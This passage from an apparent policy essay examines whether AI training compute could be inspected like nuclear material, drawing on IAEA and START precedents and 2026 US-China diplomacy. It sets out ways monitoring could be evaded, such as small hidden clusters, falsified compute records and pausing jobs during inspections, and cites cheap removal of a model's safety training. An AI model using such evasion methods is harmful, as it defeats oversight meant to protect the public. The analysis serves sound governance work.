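At that rate, a result that first took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. For a 90-day run at 40 per cent of full speed, the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 to about 5,400 and then to 900. The original cluster would draw about 32 megawatts, which a satellite could spot, but the cluster needed a year later would draw a little over 5 megawatts and might escape notice. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover the repeat run after one year, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover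 it after two.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* from only three families of models, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. Many improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If so, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the average suggests. But even a yearly halving of the compute needed would cause trouble, because the number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to about 700 in the five and a half years that secure meters would take on the quickest estimate.

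In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some quite capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

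On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that what mattered was how much compute the more dangerous abilities required, and that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest could have used more. He is right that the disclosure leaves this possibility open. But if the more dangerous abilities do need more than 10²⁶ operations now, better algorithms will probably reduce that amount.

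How much this matters depends on what governments want to achieve. If they want to watch whoever is building the world's most capable model, that developer will probably still need a great many chips. But if they want to keep everyone from building a model with a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, they will have to look for a smaller number of chips each year.

The obvious response is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could do this whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. But each reduction would bring in more sites, and the search for hidden sites would fail before the monitoring of declared chips did. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring declared chips would become more expensive but could still work, because inspectors would be watching every chip anyway.

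Developers could also propose limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) discusses such limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But a later stage, reinforcement learning, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. A compute monitor that counted only the first stage would also miss these improvements.

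### Chips and plutonium compared

| | Nuclear material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Chips, one at a time, and their hours of work |
| Amount that matters | About 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb | 10²⁶ operations in the example, and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later |
| Measurement error | Less than 0.3 per cent in the 1967 West Valley test | About 6 per cent, if Dean and Larsen's measures work |
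| Sign of a diversion | Material is missing | The chips are still there, but the records are false |
| Hidden sites | Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991 | Sites below about 10 megawatts can look like ordinary buildings |
| What the cheat gains | Material for a limited number of bombs | A file that the owner can copy |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can dissolve, stick in pipes and change form as it moves through a plant. Each chip can also carry a serial number. If a register lists 100,000 chips and an inspector finds 99,990, the inspector knows that exactly ten are missing.

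How long the chips run is much harder to check. Dean and Larsen think that with extra auditing, the error in a company's compute records could be as low as about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all its computing, a company with the cluster in the example could hide about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly more than it would need to repeat, a year later, a result that had taken 10²⁶ operations.

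Advance notice matters more for inspections of AI compute than for inspections of nuclear material. A week's warning does limited harm to a count of plutonium, but a data centre's operator can stop a forbidden job within minutes and run a permitted one while the inspectors are there. Occasional visits can confirm the number of chips, but checking how they are used takes continuous monitoring or records that the owner cannot alter.

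If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, a simple fallback is to ask the owner to switch them off and then check that the power stays off.

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor AI training because it takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. He compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, which inspectors can monitor while it happens. Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock up, but Belfield says this is true only of a finished model. His argument is good for large training runs, but not for what people do with a model afterwards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, which inspectors would not detect by monitoring chips.

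Some critics argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply evidence. The Soviet Union's resistance to safeguards until 1963 also suggests that governments agreed less about the nuclear danger than these critics assume. Inspectors also face a technical problem because they need a limit to check against. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed below some number of operations, someone still has to show that this number is the right limit.

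Others say that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield points to its success in building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance, and notes that its rules were also limited at first. The Iraqi case is still a reason to doubt using the IAEA as a model, because a compute monitor would also be weakest at finding secret sites.

Inspectors could also steal secrets, as West German industry feared in 1967. The risk may be greater with AI, because a thief who copies a model has the whole product. Belfield describes a possible safeguard in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be running an undeclared job, but the auditor learns nothing about the job itself. Rerunning a company's work would reveal far more, so it would require computers that both sides trusted to keep the data secret. Baker and colleagues list building such computers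 as an unsolved problem.

The hardest objection to answer is that compute may stop being a good guide to what a model can do. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or training became easy to spread across many sites. He thought that by 2030 the largest runs could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4.

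McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research, but thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up that research. Dean and Larsen's records would suit this approach better than a limit on single runs, because they cover all of a company's computing, including its experiments. Inspectors would then have to judge what each job was for, and Dean and Larsen admit it is hard to define exactly which work makes AI more capable.

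## What the United States and China would have to agree

Most of the chips that inspectors would want to count are in the United States and China. Gomes cites Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A monitoring body could achieve little without these two governments. Supporters of such a body still disagree about whether the two must agree first, and others doubt that they should agree at all.

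### Who should move first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Belfield, some critics of an "IAEA for AI" similarly think such an agency would need the key states to agree first on what the danger is and how serious it is. He lists Afina and Lewis, and Drexel and Depp, among the critics of the IAEA comparison.

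The IAEA's early years count against the strictest form of this view. The agency opened in 1957, adopted safeguards rules in 1961 and sent out its first inspectors in 1962, while Moscow was attacking inspection. It had very little to inspect, but more because of American choices than Soviet opposition. Still, the precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because the Soviet Union had signed the Statute and sat on the Board from the start, and the United States was pushing for inspection. Neither Washington nor Beijing is pushing for inspection of AI compute today.

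Belfield would begin with friendly governments. By 2024 ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, had agreed with the European Union to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test new models. He proposes that the institutes first agree on common tests. An agency would then compare companies' published safety policies with the rules, try out remote monitoring and eventually audit data centres. A country could import the newest chips only if the agency had certified its national rules. Agreements with adversaries come last, as the fifth stage of a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI. He warns that building these institutions could take decades.

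This is fairly close to what happened with reactors. The Western majority on the IAEA's Board wrote the 1961 rules without Soviet support, and Japan seems to have come under IAEA inspection under those rules. But America's closest allies won an exemption in 1958, and its AI-producing allies might ask for the same. Moscow also had a good reason to support safeguards later, since the agency might one day inspect West Germany while leaving Soviet plants alone. China would have no comparable reason to join an agency of America's allies unless the agency also inspected American data centres, which Beijing has most cause to worry about.

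A treaty between the two governments could work without an agency. The obvious model is START, the series of treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, reduced their long-range nuclear weapons and inspected each other's. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared START with the IAEA and three other arrangements to draw lessons for AI, but did not recommend it over an agency.

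The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also wants the two governments to deal with each other directly, but asks for less than a treaty. In her view, each side needs to see enough of what the other fears, and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues for modest cooperation that would not require Washington to trust China, share its best models or slow down.

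In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt directly with each other to agree on a hotline and a test ban, neither of which required them to admit inspectors. Washington did not create an agency to inspect Soviet missile sites until 1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Given that record, a treaty between the United States and China that requires inspections may be harder to get than an international agency, although the treaty would cover the sites that matter most.

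President Donald Trump rejects global rules for AI. At his talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, was also sceptical, warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, Thorbecke writes.

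Emelyanov's speech in September 1962 made Soviet support for inspection seem unattainable, but he voted for it nine months later. Public hostility is therefore weak evidence that a government will never agree. But Moscow gave up nothing it valued in 1963, so its reversal does not show whether a government would let inspectors into its own leading programme. The sceptics may well be right that it would not.

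### Opening their own programmes

Neither superpower had to open its weapons programme to the IAEA in the 1960s. The agency could still do its job, which was to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

In the 1960s, the superpowers agreed to inspect other countries and exempt themselves. A similar agreement for AI would be nearly worthless, because an agency that exempted the United States and China could reach only about a tenth of the world's AI cluster performance. It would also miss most of the companies that matter. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and the leading developers are American or Chinese.

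Other treaties have let inspectors into the great powers' own sites. Wasil and colleagues describe the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states, including the United States and China. But its members had promised to destroy their chemical weapons, so a government that kept its word had no arsenal left to protect. AI companies, by contrast, would keep building and selling what the inspectors examined.

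START is a closer match, because both sides kept many of their weapons and still let each other's inspectors in. Under START I, inspectors could visit suspect sites at short notice. At certain plants, they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. New START later dropped this permanent monitoring, perhaps because it was expensive and the two sides trusted each other more.

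Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could confirm that no chips had left, but not what the chips were computing. A START inspector could count missiles without learning how a warhead worked, but an inspector who checks training runs gets much closer to the secrets that make a company's models valuable.

The United States has refused access on these grounds before. According to Wasil and colleagues, it rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. That treaty still has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty, and the world found out from defectors.

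The gap in computing between the two countries makes limits harder to agree on than openness. The United States has about five times China's share, so it would lose more from a common ceiling, which would let China catch up. A freeze at present levels would keep China behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing already sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to get there.

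Stalin faced a similar offer in 1946, when the Baruch Plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union built its own bomb first and voted for international inspection 14 years after testing it. China might also prefer to catch up before it negotiates.

### What to report and what to forbid

The IAEA's 1961 rules required a state to account for the plutonium it produced and not to use it for weapons, but set no limit on the amount. An agreement on AI could begin just as modestly. Belfield suggests that companies give their governments advance notice of large training runs, a step that could later grow into a risk assessment and then a requirement for approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and prevent runs above a ceiling through export controls, production quotas and chips that need a licence to operate.

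An agreement only to report would avoid the dispute over who has to stop. Each government would know more about what the other was building, but neither would have an agreed right to object.

A ban would require the two governments to fear the same thing, and they only partly do. In September China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction. Bessent also complains about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, so cyber threats look like the most promising common ground. But neither government is likely to give up its own cyber weapons, and a limit on compute would do little about deepfakes, which people can make with fairly small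 models.

### Which sites, and what stays exempt

The 1963 exchange of visits, in which American and Soviet atomic officials showed each other roughly comparable sites, may be a more useful precedent than the IAEA for choosing which sites to visit. The United States and China could start with a few data centres each, pairing each American site with a comparable Chinese one. But the United States has much more computing, so equal numbers of visits would leave more of its capacity unseen.

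China might also have to declare chips it was never supposed to have. American prosecutors have broken up the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes describes. On 3 December Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, PBS News reported. American officials could use an honest Chinese register of such chips to trace the sellers, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty before handing it over.

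Both governments would also want to exempt military computing. The nuclear powers' offers to the IAEA covered only civil plants, which other countries could accept because they already knew that these states had the bomb. An exemption for AI would be much more damaging, since the same chips can serve a company one month and an army the next. If three-quarters of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted are in the United States, exempting 1 per cent of the American total would exclude about 150,000 chips from monitoring. At the speed of Nvidia's H100, those chips could complete four separate runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

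The two countries could get around this by exempting what their armed forces do with a finished model but keeping military chips on the register. Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's missile sites, so military secrecy does not rule out all inspection. The AI promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions, would not help here because it concerns how armies use AI, which inspectors could not check by counting chips.

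### Third countries

A developer that faced limits at home could rent computing abroad, so the two governments would need a common policy towards other countries. Gomes cites a 2024 count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing. Thirty of those countries had regions that offered the kind of chips that AI uses. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions and the rest of the world had 52, so computing for rent is spread much more widely than the total performance figures suggest.

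The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle the same matter for reactors, and it took them until 1968. It was difficult because, as Britain explained in 1959, no supplier wanted to insist on safeguards while a rival sold without them. China is now a supplier too. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. China would have to ask those partners to accept inspectors, as the United States asked its fuel customers to do in the 1960s.

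The partners would want something in return. The IAEA attracted members by offering technical help, and Belfield proposes an AI agency that would likewise both spread benefits and check for misuse. Gomes warns that restrictions without an alternative push users towards providers nobody oversees. A country with no AI industry has less to fear from inspectors than India did in 1963, but it would still notice if the United States and China wrote rules for others and exempted themselves.

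### Chips as payment

The United States used its nuclear fuel to persuade reluctant customers to accept IAEA inspectors, and Belfield would use advanced chips in the same way. China is much harder to persuade. The most advanced chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply, AsiaOne reported. He thought they were "probably many years behind".

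If he is right, Beijing would value better chips highly. But selling them would shrink the American lead, which Washington most wants to keep and which Bessent regards as the best defence against Chinese models. Chinese commentators generally think that more American curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. If that happens, American chips will become less useful in a bargain each year, and the best time to offer them is now. The United States lost some of its influence over nuclear customers in a similar way once other suppliers had uranium to sell.

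Thorbecke would keep chips out of the talks and writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". This would protect the safety talks from the next trade dispute, but it would remove the main thing Washington has to offer. The superpowers cooperated on safeguards in the 1960s without such a concession, but neither was opening its own most valuable sites to inspectors.

### Who inspects

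IAEA inspectors work for the agency, and a state can refuse any of them by name. Under START, each side sent its own officials to inspect the other. An American agency trained inspectors to visit Russian facilities and escorted the Russian inspectors who came to the United States. Governments trust their own inspectors most, but the United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, especially in an AI laboratory.

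The two countries might borrow from the compromise that ended the dispute over EURATOM. Each country's own inspectors could do the detailed work on training records, while foreign inspectors counted chips and tested a sample of the results. Belfield describes a looser proposal from Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify each country's regulator instead of monitoring companies itself, much as international aviation and shipping bodies do. Washington and Beijing would find that easier to accept, but each would then largely have to trust the other's regulator.

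An agency would also need a governing board. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA's Board now has 35 members, with 13 seats guaranteed to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A similar rule would give the United States and China guaranteed seats but no veto. The Soviet Union could tolerate losing votes on the Board before 1963 because the rules never applied to its own plants. A government whose own data centres were subject to the rules would find losing votes much harder to accept.

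### What follows a breach

The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but its Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council did this to Iran after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. This route would fail against the United States or China, because either could veto the sanctions.

START left disputes to a joint commission that met in private and decided by consensus. Either side could block a finding, so the main deterrent to violations was that the other side could stop complying too. This arrangement depended on relations between the two countries. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but this had become much harder to verify.

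Even without missile inspections, each side had its satellites, and an arsenal takes years to change much. But if AI inspections stopped for six months, a developer could complete two 90-day training runs, and satellites could not show what the chips had been used for. An AI agreement would therefore have to require governments to give warning before shutting inspectors out, or provide for equipment that would keep recording if they did.

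China would also have to consider what happens if the United States withdraws from the agreement. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. A government that expects the same treatment will want to receive the promised benefits before it opens its sites to inspectors.

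### The diplomacy of 2026

The two governments have not agreed to any of these terms. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that by September they had signed nothing on AI, and the chips Washington had licensed for China had not shipped.

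The United States and China made a little more progress when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight items.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House's wording is almost the same as the Chinese text's, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. Neither government mentions chips, compute or inspection in its three sentences on the dialogue and the channel.

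Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The hotline agreement of June 1963 was also modest, and the test ban followed within two months, but the superpowers had already been negotiating a test ban for years. The United States and China have barely started to discuss limits on AI.

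The dialogue seems to have begun in November. Bessent said the two countries had launched it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China had some leverage because its suspension of a ban on selling the United States critical minerals such as gallium and germanium was due to expire that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

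The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent added the pledge about military decisions in a television interview the next day, whereas the hotline agreement of 1963 was a signed text. Voice of America did not find the pledge in any written statement from the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

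Other governments have tried to start without them. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada but not the United States or China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, The Next Web reported. This is a much weaker start than Belfield proposed, because the signatories did not make access to chips depend on following the rules.

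Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. After Eisenhower's 1953 speech, governments took about four years to open the IAEA and over three more to adopt its first safeguards rules, even though one superpower wanted them.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs and chips are likely to take up much of the meeting.
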